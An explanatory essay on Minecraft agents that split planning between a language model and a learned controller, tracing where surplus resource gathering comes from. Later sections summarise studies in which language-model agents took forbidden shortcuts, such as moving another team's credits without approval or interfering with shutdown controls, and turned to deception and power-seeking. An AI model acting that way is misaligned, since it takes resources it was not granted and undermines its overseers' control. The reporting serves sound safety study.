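# Minecraft agents that pair a language-model planner with a learned controller, and where their resource gathering comes from

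## Minecraft's crafting chain and the agents that split planning from control

Minecraft is a video game from the Swedish company Mojang Studios in which a player walks through a world of cubic blocks, breaks them to collect materials, and uses the materials to build or craft things. The game sets no compulsory goal, and every new world has a different landscape. AI researchers use it as a test bed because making even a simple tool takes many steps in the right order, and an agent can play it as people do, with a screen, keyboard and mouse.

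A common design for Minecraft agents, the hybrid agent, combines a planner with a controller. The planner is a language model that turns a task such as "make a wooden pickaxe" into subgoals such as "chop a tree". The controller is a separate neural network that takes in recent screen images and the current subgoal and produces key presses and mouse movements. The interface between them consists of the subgoal's wording, its encoding, how long it stays in force, and the check that ends it. JARVIS-1 and the Optimus agents are the best-known examples of this design. When a hybrid agent collects more wood than its task needs, it is not obvious whether the planner, the controller or the interface is at fault, or whether anything is.

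### Survival play and the crafting chain

In survival mode the player starts with nothing and has to gather every material by hand. Hunger and monsters are constant nuisances. A player who dies drops everything, and dropped items vanish after five minutes.

The crafting chain starts with wood. The player hits a tree until a log breaks loose and floats in the air. According to Minecraft's official crafting guide, the log goes into the player's inventory when they walk near it. One log makes four planks, and four planks make a crafting table, which the player needs for making tools.

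The first tool worth having is a wooden pickaxe, because bare hands cannot collect stone. Fandom's Minecraft Wiki gives the recipe for any pickaxe as two sticks and three units of material, here planks. Two planks make four sticks. A player starting with an empty inventory therefore needs nine planks: four for the crafting table, two for the sticks, and three for the pickaxe. Two logs give only eight planks, so the player has to cut a third.

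| Step | Planks spent | Planks in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 3 logs into planks | 0 | 12 |
| Make the crafting table | 4 | 8 |
| Make 4 sticks | 2 | 6 |
| Make the pickaxe head | 3 | 3 |

Three planks and two of the four sticks are left over, only because planks and sticks are crafted in batches of four. Sportskeeda's player guide *How to make wooden pickaxe in Minecraft* gives the same minimum of three logs and also mentions the leftovers.

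The rest of the crafting chain starts with the wooden pickaxe, which breaks stone into cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe mines iron ore, which the furnace smelts into ingots for an iron pickaxe, and the iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, timed hired players on this route. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds, wooden tools after 1.2 minutes and stone tools after 2.3 minutes, and fewer than half had a diamond pickaxe after 20 minutes. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, count at least 13 subgoals to obtain one diamond.

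*BAR* (2025), a planning method for Minecraft, calculates the materials a task requires by working backward from the final item. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds and two sticks, mining the diamonds takes an iron pickaxe, and so on down to the first log. The method then adds up the amounts for each item. Any claim that an agent gathered too much depends on these totals being correct.

### Why the planner and the controller are separate

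Minecraft runs at 20 frames a second, and an agent using the human controls has to choose an action for every frame. Breaking one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, or three seconds of holding the button down with the camera steady. A large language model can give the recipe for a pickaxe, but it cannot respond at that rate. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on six types of game, not including Minecraft, in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol needed about 19 seconds per response, enough time for a Minecraft controller to act 380 times. The language model beat a faster decision model in five of the six when the games were paused while it computed, but when the games kept running it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, compared with 13.51 for the faster model.

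The opposite choice, a fast network with no planner, fails because only a small network can keep up with the pace of motor control, and small networks are bad at planning, as the robotics review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains. Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026) give much the same reason in *TaskFrame* for splitting their Minecraft agent. Robot builders have settled on a similar split, in which a larger model interprets the task several times a second and a small one moves the arm more than a hundred times a second.

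Speed is now a weaker argument for splitting planning from control. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) builds its controller from a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images), and the controller acts at the full 20 frames a second. The system still has a slower planner above the controller, because controllers of this kind typically have no way to track progress through a long task or reason about which steps depend on others.

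Memory is a large part of the problem. Wang and colleagues trained TaskFrame's controller on windows of 21 frames, and they list its one second of history among the system's limitations. *MrSteve* (2024) similarly criticizes STEVE-1, which it calls the most widely used instruction-following controller, for keeping its memory in a queue where new frames push out old ones. Such a controller keeps no running count of the logs it has cut. Its only record of what happened a minute ago is whatever the screen still shows, such as the row of carried items along the bottom. If the agent is to stop at three logs, something outside the controller usually has to count them.

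### One subgoal, from text to key presses

Suppose the task is to make a wooden pickaxe and the inventory is empty. The planner writes a list of steps, and the first amounts to "mine 3 logs". In the example Wang and colleagues put in the DEPS planner's prompt, each step is a line of Python-like code with an object, a number and a tool. The interface passes the step to the controller, often after converting it into a goal embedding, a vector of numbers that specifies the subgoal. The controller is a policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_k)$, which gives the probability of each action $a_t$ at time $t$ given the current state $s_t$ and the subgoal $g_k$. It picks an action twenty times a second, turning the camera a few degrees, pressing the forward key, and then attacking repeatedly once the trunk fills the middle of the screen. The log breaks loose, the character walks into it, and the inventory count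 rises by one. The controller then starts on the next log and continues until a stop condition, such as a time limit or an inventory check, ends the subgoal and brings up "craft planks". TaskFrame's controller cannot detect when a subgoal is complete, so an outside procedure has to make the switch. Tang and colleagues point out that switching too early leaves the subgoal unfinished, while switching too late wastes actions and can undo progress.

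The number three is explicit in the planner's text, but the encoding may not preserve it, and the stop condition may not check it.

### How a controller gets its habits

Most controllers begin with behavioural cloning, which means training a network to predict the action a demonstrator took. Given a recording of $T$ frames $o_1, \ldots, o_T$ and the demonstrator's actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

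$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t).$$

The sum is small when the network gives high probability to what the player did. Baker and colleagues trained VPT this way on about 70,000 hours of online video, after a second network had inferred the key presses from the footage. The formula has no term for a task or a recipe, so if the players in the videos tend to cut a few more trees than they need, VPT is trained to predict the extra cutting too.

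Reinforcement learning fine-tuning often comes next. The trained network plays the game, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Baker and colleagues rewarded their network for each item on the route to a diamond pickaxe, up to a set quantity for most items. Tang and colleagues scored whole attempts on completion, progress and execution cost, with penalties for failure. Only the second reward scheme directly encourages the network to finish quickly, though I would not read too much into a difference between two training recipes.

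Either kind of training can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. For example, if every training episode began with an empty inventory, more logs would always mean progress towards the pickaxe, so "collect logs" and "collect what the pickaxe needs" would fit the training equally well. Starting the controller with a stack of planks would separate the two goals. If it ignored the planks and skilfully felled the nearest tree, it would have misgeneralised, whereas swinging at the air beside the trunk would only show that it was bad at chopping.

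### Three kinds of gathering

The recipe requires some gathering, like the three logs for the pickaxe. The agent also gathers spares in case it loses something or runs short. Some of what it gathers has no use, either for the task or as a spare.

Precaution is often sensible in Minecraft, where tools wear out and lava destroys whatever falls into it. The reward in Baker and colleagues even allowed for it. Crafting every item on their list takes 5 logs, but they rewarded up to 8, on the grounds that extra logs can serve as fuel or replace a missing table or sticks. (The agent rarely bothered to collect them.)

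Surplus can be measured item by item:

$$\text{surplus} = \text{amount obtained} - \text{amount required, given the starting inventory}$$

An agent's log surplus depends on what it starts with. If it starts with nothing and cuts three logs for a wooden pickaxe, its surplus is zero. If it starts with a crafting table, it needs only five planks, which two logs cover, so cutting three gives a surplus of one. Raw materials such as logs are a fairer measure than items that come in batches, because even a flawless player ends up with a surplus of three planks.

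The formula doesn't distinguish useful spares from useless extras, and a positive result can also have more ordinary causes. The character automatically picks up items it walks past, whatever the subgoal. An agent that loses two logs in lava and cuts two more has obtained five while never holding more than three. A subgoal that runs 15 seconds too long leaves time for up to five more logs, at three seconds each, if the trees are close together. The choice of endpoint can also make needed items count as surplus. *WISE* (2026), a paper on long Minecraft tasks, describes an agent that comes across a cow on its way to collect wood, and argues that an ideal agent would recognise the chance to meet a later subgoal. The beef is surplus if measured against the wood subgoal, even though the whole task requires it.

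Surplus alone does not show an acquisitive tendency, meaning a disposition to gather surplus even when the task does not need it or gathering is penalized. One tally from one episode cannot show what the agent would do under those other conditions. Testing for the tendency requires, at a minimum, giving the agent its materials in advance or penalizing each extra log, then checking whether it keeps chopping.

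### Four places to look

When a hybrid agent gathers more than its task needs, there are four possible causes, and more than one can apply to the same agent.

- The planner asks for too much, because it miscounts the recipe or because its training text is full of advice to stock up.
- The controller gathers out of habit, because its demonstrations or rewards taught it to keep going whatever the subgoal says.
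- The interface loses the amount, through vague wording, an encoding that drops the number, or a stop condition that fires late.
- The task itself makes extra gathering useful or unavoidable, through its recipes, its dangers or its scoring.

The question is relevant beyond Minecraft because resource acquisition is a standard example in AI safety of a subgoal that is useful for many different final goals, so an agent might pursue it without being asked. Some evidence suggests that language models can behave in a related way without a controller. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 language-model agents that had to consume resources every day to survive, and altered the values expressed in their instructions. Under some of the altered values, the agents turned to deception and power-seeking. But the study changed those values deliberately, and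 the agents acted by choosing from a short menu of moves in text, so the result suggests at most that the planner is a possible source of surplus resource gathering in Minecraft.

Knowing which part failed also matters in practice because the repairs are so different. A planner that writes "mine 10 logs" may need only a better prompt or a recipe table. A controller that does not follow its subgoal probably needs new training data or a new reward, which costs far more and would not fix a stop condition that never checks the inventory.

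## How JARVIS-1 and the Optimus agents turn a task into subgoals

JARVIS-1 and the Optimus agents revise their plans as they play. The simplest planners instead ask a language model for a complete list of subgoals at the start and follow it to the end, which rarely works for long Minecraft tasks. One missing step blocks everything after it, and even a correct plan can fail when a pickaxe breaks or the nearby trees are the wrong kind. JARVIS-1 and the Optimus agents differ in what the language model reads before it writes a plan, which largely determines where the number in a subgoal like "mine 9 logs" comes from.

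### DEPS and replanning after a failure

JARVIS-1 builds on DEPS, the 2023 planner whose name stands for "describe, explain, plan and select". In DEPS, the language model writes a full plan at the start. When a subgoal fails, a program turns the game's own data, such as the inventory and the type of landscape, into a short description. The language model uses the description to explain the failure, perhaps that the agent tried to mine diamonds before making an iron pickaxe, and then writes a new plan. Each round adds to the prompt:

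$$p_t = \text{concat}(p_{t-1}, d_t, e_t), \qquad P_t = f_{\text{LM}}(p_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the description, $e_t$ the explanation, $p_t$ the prompt and $P_t$ the new plan. Earlier mistakes stay in the prompt, so the model can avoid repeating them, but the prompt eventually fills up. Codex, the language model Wang and colleagues used, had room for seven or eight rounds.

The "select" part of DEPS is a small network that predicts how many steps each available subgoal would take. If the plan needs coal and iron ore, in either order, the selector favours whichever is quicker to reach. The selector affects the order in which the agent gathers resources, but not how much it gathers.

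Wang and colleagues ran each of 71 tasks 30 times. The agent succeeded in 0.6% of attempts at iron-stage tasks, such as making a rail, without replanning, and in 12.6% with as many rounds of replanning as the prompt allowed. It obtained a diamond in 0.59% of attempts, with a limit of 12,000 steps, or ten minutes of play. They presumably ran the diamond task many more than 30 times, since one success in 30 would be 3.3%. The same planner got the diamond half the time in a text-only version of the game that had recipes and mining rules but no controller. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the drop in success on the harder tasks to the controller.

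### What JARVIS-1's planner reads

*JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai et al., 2023) kept the replanning loop and added a memory of past plans. Its planner is a GPT model that reads only text, so it relies on MineCLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches Minecraft footage, to describe the screen. MineCLIP compares the current view with about 1,000 prepared texts, typically ones like a mention of sheep on a plain with acacia trees, and those that match well enough go into the prompt. Templates add the agent's location, health and inventory. The inventory matters most for avoiding surplus, because if a task needs three logs and the prompt shows that the agent has two, the planner can request only one more.

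Each entry in the memory contains a task, the situation at the time and a plan that worked. To find useful entries, the language model reasons backward from the requested item. An enchanting table, for example, takes a book, diamonds and obsidian, so the model looks for past plans for those. CLIP, a general network for matching images with text, finds stored tasks with similar wording and then ranks them by how closely their recorded scenes resemble the current one. The best matches go into the prompt as examples. In symbols, the probability of writing plan $y$ for task $x$ is approximately

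$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z),$$

where the sum runs over the retrieved plans $z$, $p_\eta$ is the retrieval step and $p_\theta$ is the language model.

The plans JARVIS-1 retrieves from memory include item quantities. It stores only successful plans, and a plan succeeds if the agent obtains the target item in time. JARVIS-1 would therefore store a plan that specified six logs for a three-log task as a good example, provided the agent finished in time.

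### Checking, replanning and practising

Before JARVIS-1 acts, its language model checks the plan line by line. It lists the expected inventory after each step and looks for steps that lack a tool or material. The prompt includes an example plan for a wooden axe that omits the crafting table. After the first three steps, the agent would have ten planks and four sticks but nowhere to craft the axe, so the model predicts that step 4 will fail.

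The check detects only shortages of materials, so a plan that calls for more than the task needs, such as ten logs for a wooden axe, would pass.

When a step fails during play, the language model receives the failed action and the current inventory, explains the error and writes a new plan, much as in DEPS. Wang and colleagues report that JARVIS-1 usually needed two or three rounds to reach a workable plan, while DEPS needed more than six. They credit JARVIS-1's memory, which gives the model a better first plan.

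The plans in memory come from practice. In each round, the language model proposes tasks by choosing ones from a pool that suit what the agent can already do. Several copies of the agent attempt these tasks in parallel and share one memory. The chosen tasks roughly followed the crafting chain, with harder materials later. After four passes through the pool, the memory held 425 successful runs. The language model's weights did not change during practice, so everything the agent learned was in the stored plans.

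JARVIS-1 gathers items that no user asked for only during practice. Even then, every task has a target item, and JARVIS-1 carries over the plan to later tasks rather than the items it gathered, so this gathering doesn't seem to reflect an acquisitive tendency.

### Which subgoals reach the learned controller

JARVIS-1's plans contain two main kinds of subgoal, mining and crafting. STEVE-1, a version of VPT with extra training to follow instructions, handles the mining but not the crafting or smelting. According to the appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper, the game environment carries those out directly when it receives a command with the item's name, although the main text emphasizes that the agent plays through the normal human interface.

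Optimus-1 and Optimus-2 use the same shortcut. Luo and colleagues point out that a planner with ready-made commands gets different support than an agent that does everything with keyboard and mouse, and that a fair comparison has to account for which component does which part of the work.

Because of the shortcut, the controller in these agents never crafts anything, so it can't directly cause a surplus of planks or sticks. A surplus of logs, stone or ore could come from either the plan or the controller.

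Before a mining subgoal reaches STEVE-1, another prompt splits it into fields. In the example for "mine 3 logs", the instruction field contains "chop down trees to mine logs" and a separate field contains the number 3. STEVE-1 receives only the instruction, so it doesn't get the number in this example.

### A JARVIS-1 plan for a pair of shears

The project website for *JARVIS-1* shows how the agent's plan for making shears changed over three passes through the practice tasks. Shears take two iron ingots, and the agent started with only an iron axe.

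The first plan ordered three logs and three pieces of cobblestone, and it failed because it had no furnace. The second added eight cobblestone for a furnace but sometimes ran out of fuel. The third added a log to burn:

| Subgoal | Quantity | Likely source of the number | Carried out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine logs | 4 | Prompt example (3), plus 1 after fuel ran out | STEVE-1 |
| Craft planks | 12 | Prompt example | Game command |
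| Craft a crafting table | 1 | Prompt example | Game command |
| Craft sticks | 4 | Prompt example | Game command |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | 1 | Language model | Game command |
| Mine cobblestone | 11 | Language model, revised from 3 | STEVE-1 |
| Craft a furnace | 1 | Language model, added after a failure | Game command |
| Craft a stone pickaxe | 1 | Language model | Game command |
| Mine iron ore | 2 | Language model | STEVE-1 |
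| Smelt iron ingots | 2 | Language model | Game command |
| Craft shears | 1 | The task | Game command |

The planning prompt includes the same worked example as the DEPS prompt, a wooden axe with three logs, 12 planks, four sticks and a crafting table. The plan for shears begins with exactly these amounts, so the language model probably copied them, although it could also have calculated them or taken them from a retrieved plan. The amount of cobblestone did not come from the example, which contains no stone. It rose from three to 11 as the agent practised, and 11 is exactly the amount needed, with eight for the furnace and three for the pickaxe.

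Only the fourth log could count as surplus, because the plan leaves three planks unused, enough furnace fuel to smelt two ingots. But the second plan left the same three planks, and the agent still ran out of fuel at times. The smelting command may therefore not use planks, in which case the log was necessary. Either way, the planner added only one log, and did so in response to a failure.

### Optimus-1's recipe graph

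JARVIS-1's language model must have already learned the recipes or get them from examples. Optimus-1 (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) looks them up in a directed graph, where each point is an object and each arrow leads from a material to something it helps to make. For instance, sticks and diamonds both point to a diamond sword, and an iron pickaxe comes before the diamonds.

To plan a task, a program finds the target item in the graph and extracts everything that leads to it. It then sorts the result so that each item comes after its materials. GPT-4V, a GPT model that accepts images, receives this ordered list together with the task and the current screen, and writes all the subgoals at once:

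$$g_1, \ldots, g_n = p_\theta(o, t, p_\eta(t))$$

Here $o$ is the screen image, $t$ is the task, and $p_\eta(t)$ is the part of the graph needed for the task. Unlike JARVIS-1's planner, GPT-4V receives the screen image directly, which helps when, for example, the task is to catch fish and the agent is in a cave.

Optimus-1 fills the graph through play. Several copies of the agent start with random equipment and random tasks, and record any recipe they discover. Li and colleagues then add knowledge for a few long tasks that the agents would be unlikely to work out themselves. As with JARVIS-1, the language model's weights stay the same, and the agent improves because it has more to look up.

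### The experience pool and the reflector

Optimus-1 also stores past attempts in a memory called the experience pool. Saving all the video would take too much space, so the agent samples one frame per second and holds 16 at a time, discarding near-duplicates. MineCLIP scores how well the frames match the current subgoal. If the score is high enough, the frames go into the pool with the subgoal's text, the plan and the agent's starting state. The pool includes failures as well as successes, whereas JARVIS-1 keeps only successes.

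The reflector uses this pool to decide whether a subgoal should continue. At regular intervals, GPT-4V looks at the current screen and at similar past cases, then gives one of three answers:

- COMPLETE moves the controller on to the next subgoal.
- CONTINUE leaves the controller alone.
- REPLAN sends the task back to the planner for a new list of subgoals.

Optimus-1's reflector can limit surplus gathering because it can end a subgoal that is going well. JARVIS-1's self-explanation starts only after a failure, and gathering too much doesn't count as one. However, the reflector runs only periodically, and it has to determine from an image whether the agent has enough logs. Unless another check ends the subgoal sooner, STEVE-1 will keep chopping until the reflector runs again.

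Optimus-1 also uses STEVE-1 as its controller. Li and colleagues call STEVE-1 the system's main limitation because it follows instructions poorly and can't carry out complex actions such as building a house.

### Optimus-2's new controller

Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Optimus-2*, kept the planner and memory from Optimus-1 and replaced STEVE-1 with a new controller called GOAP. Where STEVE-1 converts the subgoal into a goal embedding and adds it to the image features, GOAP contains a small language model that reads the subgoal as text. It chooses each action in four steps:

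1. An image network extracts features from the current frame and combines them with information about the agent's actions.
2. A memory module compresses everything since the start of the sequence into a fixed number of vectors, which Li and colleagues call behaviour tokens.
3. The language model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, reads the subgoal, the current frame and the behaviour tokens.
4. A final part taken from VPT turns the language model's output into key presses and mouse movements.

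GOAP takes the text itself as input and keeps a summary of the whole sequence, so it could in principle use the "7" in "chop 7 logs" and partly track its progress. Whether it does depends on its training.

That training combined behavioural cloning with a penalty for drifting away from VPT:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{BC} \sum_{t} -\log p_\theta(a_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}, g) + \lambda_{KL} \sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(a_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(a_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, g)\big)$$

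The first sum is the usual cloning loss, now conditioned on a subgoal $g$. The second measures how far GOAP's action probabilities $p_\theta$ are from VPT's, $q_\phi$, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the sums. Because VPT's probabilities don't depend on $g$, the second sum pulls GOAP towards what VPT would do without a subgoal. GOAP could therefore acquire any gathering habits that VPT learned from human players, along with the useful skills.

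GOAP learned from OpenAI's gameplay recordings of hired players and from a new dataset of 25,000 videos. Li and colleagues made the new dataset by having GPT-4 write instructions for STEVE-1 to carry out, and they kept a video only if STEVE-1 succeeded within two minutes. GOAP therefore learned partly by imitating STEVE-1, the controller it replaced. Requiring success within two minutes does not remove videos in which STEVE-1 collected more than the instruction asked for.

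The new dataset covers eight "atomic" tasks, meaning short skills that don't require other skills first. All eight involve gathering a resource: logs, seeds, dirt, stone, iron, gold, diamonds or redstone, a mineral players use for circuits. Logs make up 48.1% of the data, according to the supplement to *Optimus-2*.

The tests for these skills also reward quantity. On four of the eight tasks, Li and colleagues counted how many items the controller obtained in two minutes. GOAP averaged 15.0 logs, STEVE-1 11.0 and a text-following version of VPT 2.6. Since the goal was to get as many as possible, GOAP's higher score is evidence of skill, not of a tendency to accumulate items.

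### An Optimus plan for a diamond pickaxe

The supplement to *Optimus-2* prints several complete plans with quantities. This is one that GPT-4V wrote for a diamond pickaxe, next to the amounts that the recipes require:

| Subgoal | Quantity in the plan | Quantity the recipes require |
|---|---|---|
| Gather logs | 9 | 3 |
| Craft planks | 35 | 11 |
| Craft sticks | 8 | 8 |
| Craft a crafting table | 1 | 1 |
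| Craft a wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Mine cobblestone | 11 | 11 |
| Craft a furnace | 1 | 1 |
| Craft a stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Mine iron ore | 3 | 3 |
| Smelt iron ingots | 3 | 3 |
| Craft an iron pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Mine diamonds | 3 | 3 |
| Craft a diamond pickaxe | 1 | 1 |

Everything in the plan is right except the amount of wood, which is set at nine logs. The agent needs four planks for the crafting table, three for the wooden pickaxe and four for the eight sticks. Those 11 planks take three logs, and a fourth log would cover fuel for the furnace.

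The excess probably comes from the graph and not from GPT-4V. Li and colleagues gave a crafting graph to GPT-4V and another model, GLM-4V, and had both write plans. The wording of the plans varies a good deal, but whenever one gives a count for this task, it is 9 for logs, 35 for planks or 8 for sticks. The two models are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, especially one as odd as 35 planks, since planks come in fours and nine logs make 36.

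A program could arrive at 35 planks by counting two planks for every stick, when two planks actually make four sticks, and by adding a new crafting table for each of the four pickaxes. Eight sticks would then take 16 planks, the four tables another 16, and the wooden pickaxe three. The same rule produces the 13 planks in the supplement's plan for a torch, but it gives 21 for a rail and 31 for a compass, where the plans have 25 and 38. This is only a reconstruction, and at best a partial one, but the total looks more like a bug in adding up materials than a planner stocking up in case of trouble.

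Li and colleagues produced these plans to test whether GOAP could follow freely worded instructions, so they are not records of what the agent gathered in an ordinary run. But the supplement's illustration of an ordinary task, making an iron sword, shows a similar excess. In it, the agent chops seven logs and crafts 21 planks, while by the same count an iron sword also takes 11 planks, or three logs.

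The two published plans therefore suggest that their quantities came from different sources. JARVIS-1's came from the language model and its examples, and were corrected when tasks failed. The Optimus quantities probably came from a recipe table that nobody corrected, because collecting too much wood never makes a task fail. A better language model might not fix them unless it checked the graph's arithmetic instead of copying it.

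### How often the agents succeed

The main results for JARVIS-1 and the Optimus agents are success rates. An agent that makes a pickaxe in time gets the same score whether it chopped three logs or many more. Chopping six unnecessary logs takes about 18 seconds, which hardly matters in a 30-minute task.

| Agent | Task | Time limit | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS (2023) | Diamond | 10 minutes | Not clear | 0.59% |
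| JARVIS-1 (2023) | Iron pickaxe | 10 minutes | 68 | 33.8% |
| JARVIS-1 (2023) | Diamond pickaxe | 30 minutes | 692 | 6.2% |
| JARVIS-1 (2023) | Diamond pickaxe | 60 minutes | Over 300 | 12.5% |
| Optimus-1 (2024) | 16 iron tasks | 10 minutes | At least 30 each | 46.7% |
| Optimus-1 (2024) | 7 diamond tasks | 30 minutes | At least 30 each | 11.6% |
| Optimus-2 (2025) | Iron pickaxe | 10 minutes | 50 | 56.0% |
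| Optimus-2 (2025) | Diamond pickaxe | 30 minutes | 34 | 11.8% |

Wang and colleagues report a 6.2% success rate for JARVIS-1. Their text gives the time limit as 20 minutes, but their table gives it as 36,000 steps, which take 30 minutes at 20 steps a second. Doubling the time to an hour doubled the success rate. A version of VPT fine-tuned for the same task with reinforcement learning improved only from 2.5% to 3% with extra time. Wang and colleagues think the difference comes from replanning, because when JARVIS-1's pickaxe broke, the planner could tell the controller to get a new one.

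JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 were tested under different conditions, so comparing their results is less reliable than it looks. JARVIS-1 had the advantage of starting most tasks with an iron axe, whereas Optimus-1 started with nothing. But for Optimus-1, Li and colleagues raised the chance of diamonds appearing at the relevant depths from 0.0846% to 20%, to reduce the role of luck. Wang and colleagues list no such change for JARVIS-1, though they list several others that made the game safer, including permanent daylight, no hostile monsters and no loss of items on death. JARVIS-1 therefore had less reason than a normal player to carry spares.

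Li and colleagues report 8.98% for JARVIS-1 on diamond tasks, almost identical to the 8.99% in JARVIS-1's own paper. If they copied the figure instead of running JARVIS-1 in their modified world, the extra diamonds there may explain part of Optimus-1's lead on these tasks.

Optimus-2's rate for the diamond pickaxe amounts to four successes in 34 attempts, so it could easily have been several points higher or lower. Averages over whole groups of tasks are steadier. Li and colleagues report that Optimus-2 had average success rates of 53% on iron tasks and 13% on diamond tasks, compared with 46% and 11% for Optimus-1. The improvement is modest but consistent with the view that the controller was limiting the system's performance. Their ten human volunteers, who played the same tasks for the Optimus-1 study, reached 86% and about 17%.

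Progress on these task groups was slow after that. *Optimus-3* (2025) reports 55% on iron tasks and 15% on diamond tasks.

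## The case that the language-model planner is the source

The planner can cause a surplus just by listing too large a quantity. The Optimus plan for a diamond pickaxe lists nine logs when three are enough, so a controller that follows its subgoals perfectly will cut six too many. A stronger version of this view is that the planner is the only part of a hybrid agent that could gather extra for a reason.

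To gather materials ahead of need, an agent has to anticipate the need. For example, it might cut a spare log at the surface for smelting iron underground ten minutes later. The planner can anticipate this because its prompt contains the final item, the inventory and often the recipes, so it can work backward from the item to the materials. A controller with a second or so of history can't, though it may cut extra logs because it learned to in training. If an agent's surplus rises before long trips underground and falls when the inventory is already full of wood, the planner is the most likely source.

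The planner also has a large effect on what the agent obtains. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces XENON, an agent that pairs a small language model with STEVE-1. Given the true recipes, XENON succeeded in 75% of attempts at diamond tasks and 83% at iron tasks. With Optimus-1's planning method and the same language model, the rates were 10% and 22%. XENON picks one action at a time, remembers which actions failed for which items, and gives STEVE-1 a temporary instruction when it gets stuck, for example in deep water. Nobody counted spare logs in these runs, but the size of the gap suggests that the planner is more than a minor part of the agent.

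The planner's orders are also easy to compare with the recipe. If the planner is the source of the excess, the plan should already list more material than the recipe needs before the controller acts.

### Goals written as sentences

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a philosophical argument that one can find out what a language agent is trying to do by reading its files. Such an agent calls a language model repeatedly and stores its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in these files as sentences. A program determines what each kind of sentence does. The language model summarises what the agent observes, the program files the summary among the beliefs, and the model then writes a plan based on the stored beliefs and desires. The argument only requires the agent to behave as though it has beliefs and desires, whether or not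 they are real.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use an example about gathering to contrast language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers trained agents to open chests with keys, in levels with many chests and few keys. In new levels with few chests and many keys, the agents treated collecting keys as a goal in itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent would be unlikely to make this mistake. If its goal were to open chests, it would collect only as many keys as it needed, because a language model can work out that a spare key opens nothing. By the same reasoning, a planner told to make a wooden pickaxe should tell the controller to collect only three logs.

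This is awkward support for the planner view, which places the agent's goals in the planner's text but also implies that the planner will specify the right amount of resources.

This argument only partly fits a hybrid agent. The task, the plan and the inventory exist as text, but a network trained on human play turns "chop a tree" into key presses, and any habits that network has exist only in its weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow for something like this design when they suggest adding reinforcement-learning modules for narrow tasks, in case language agents turn out to be bad at skills that take practice. A module of that kind could have the key collector's problem, and then someone who read the plan would know what the agent was supposed to gather but couldn't tell whether it would do so.

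We also can't always learn from a readable plan why it calls for the quantities it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network that writes the plan remains opaque, and compare it to a human brain, since we can understand a person's plans without knowing anything about neurons. Being able to read the plan is enough to spot an excess, but it is less helpful for explaining one. The Optimus plan clearly calls for nine logs, probably because of a mistake in adding up materials, but nobody could tell that from the plan alone.

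### What language models take when they can take more

Researchers have tested language models for several behaviours related to a tendency to acquire more than they need, though always without a Minecraft controller.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) reports the most useful of these tests. The researchers gave ten models seven jobs to do through a computer terminal, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In some jobs the shortcut meant taking something, like another team's credits or the use of a computing account with higher limits. In others it meant interfering with a shutdown or maintenance control. Each model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for 168 runs per model and 1,680 in total. A program scored the runs by checking the state of the system,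 so the scores didn't depend on the models' explanations of their actions.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The reported differences between conditions imply these counts:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline plus monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline plus critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
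| Critical stakes plus a threat to existence | 3 | 1.4% |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The condition that comes closest to a test for an acquisitive tendency let the models take a shortcut that broke no rule but didn't help with the job. They took it once in 210 runs, compared with 17 times when it did help. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, and telling the models that the job was critical had no effect.

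Another of the printed examples is even closer to the question of surplus. The model GLM-5.1 had cut a cloud service's costs as far as it safely could and was still 500 credits short. It moved exactly 500 credits from another team's budget without the required approval, which was a clear violation but left no surplus. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

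The rates varied a lot by model. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they account for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released newer models since, so these figures are already out of date. The effect of usefulness seems more likely to carry over to newer models, but its exact size is uncertain because there was only one case in the useless condition and 17 in the useful one.

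In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) got more dramatic results from older models. They adapted Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid. Their agents lost energy every turn and died when it reached zero. An agent could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or attack another agent. An attack killed the victim and transferred its energy to the attacker. The prompt described the rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

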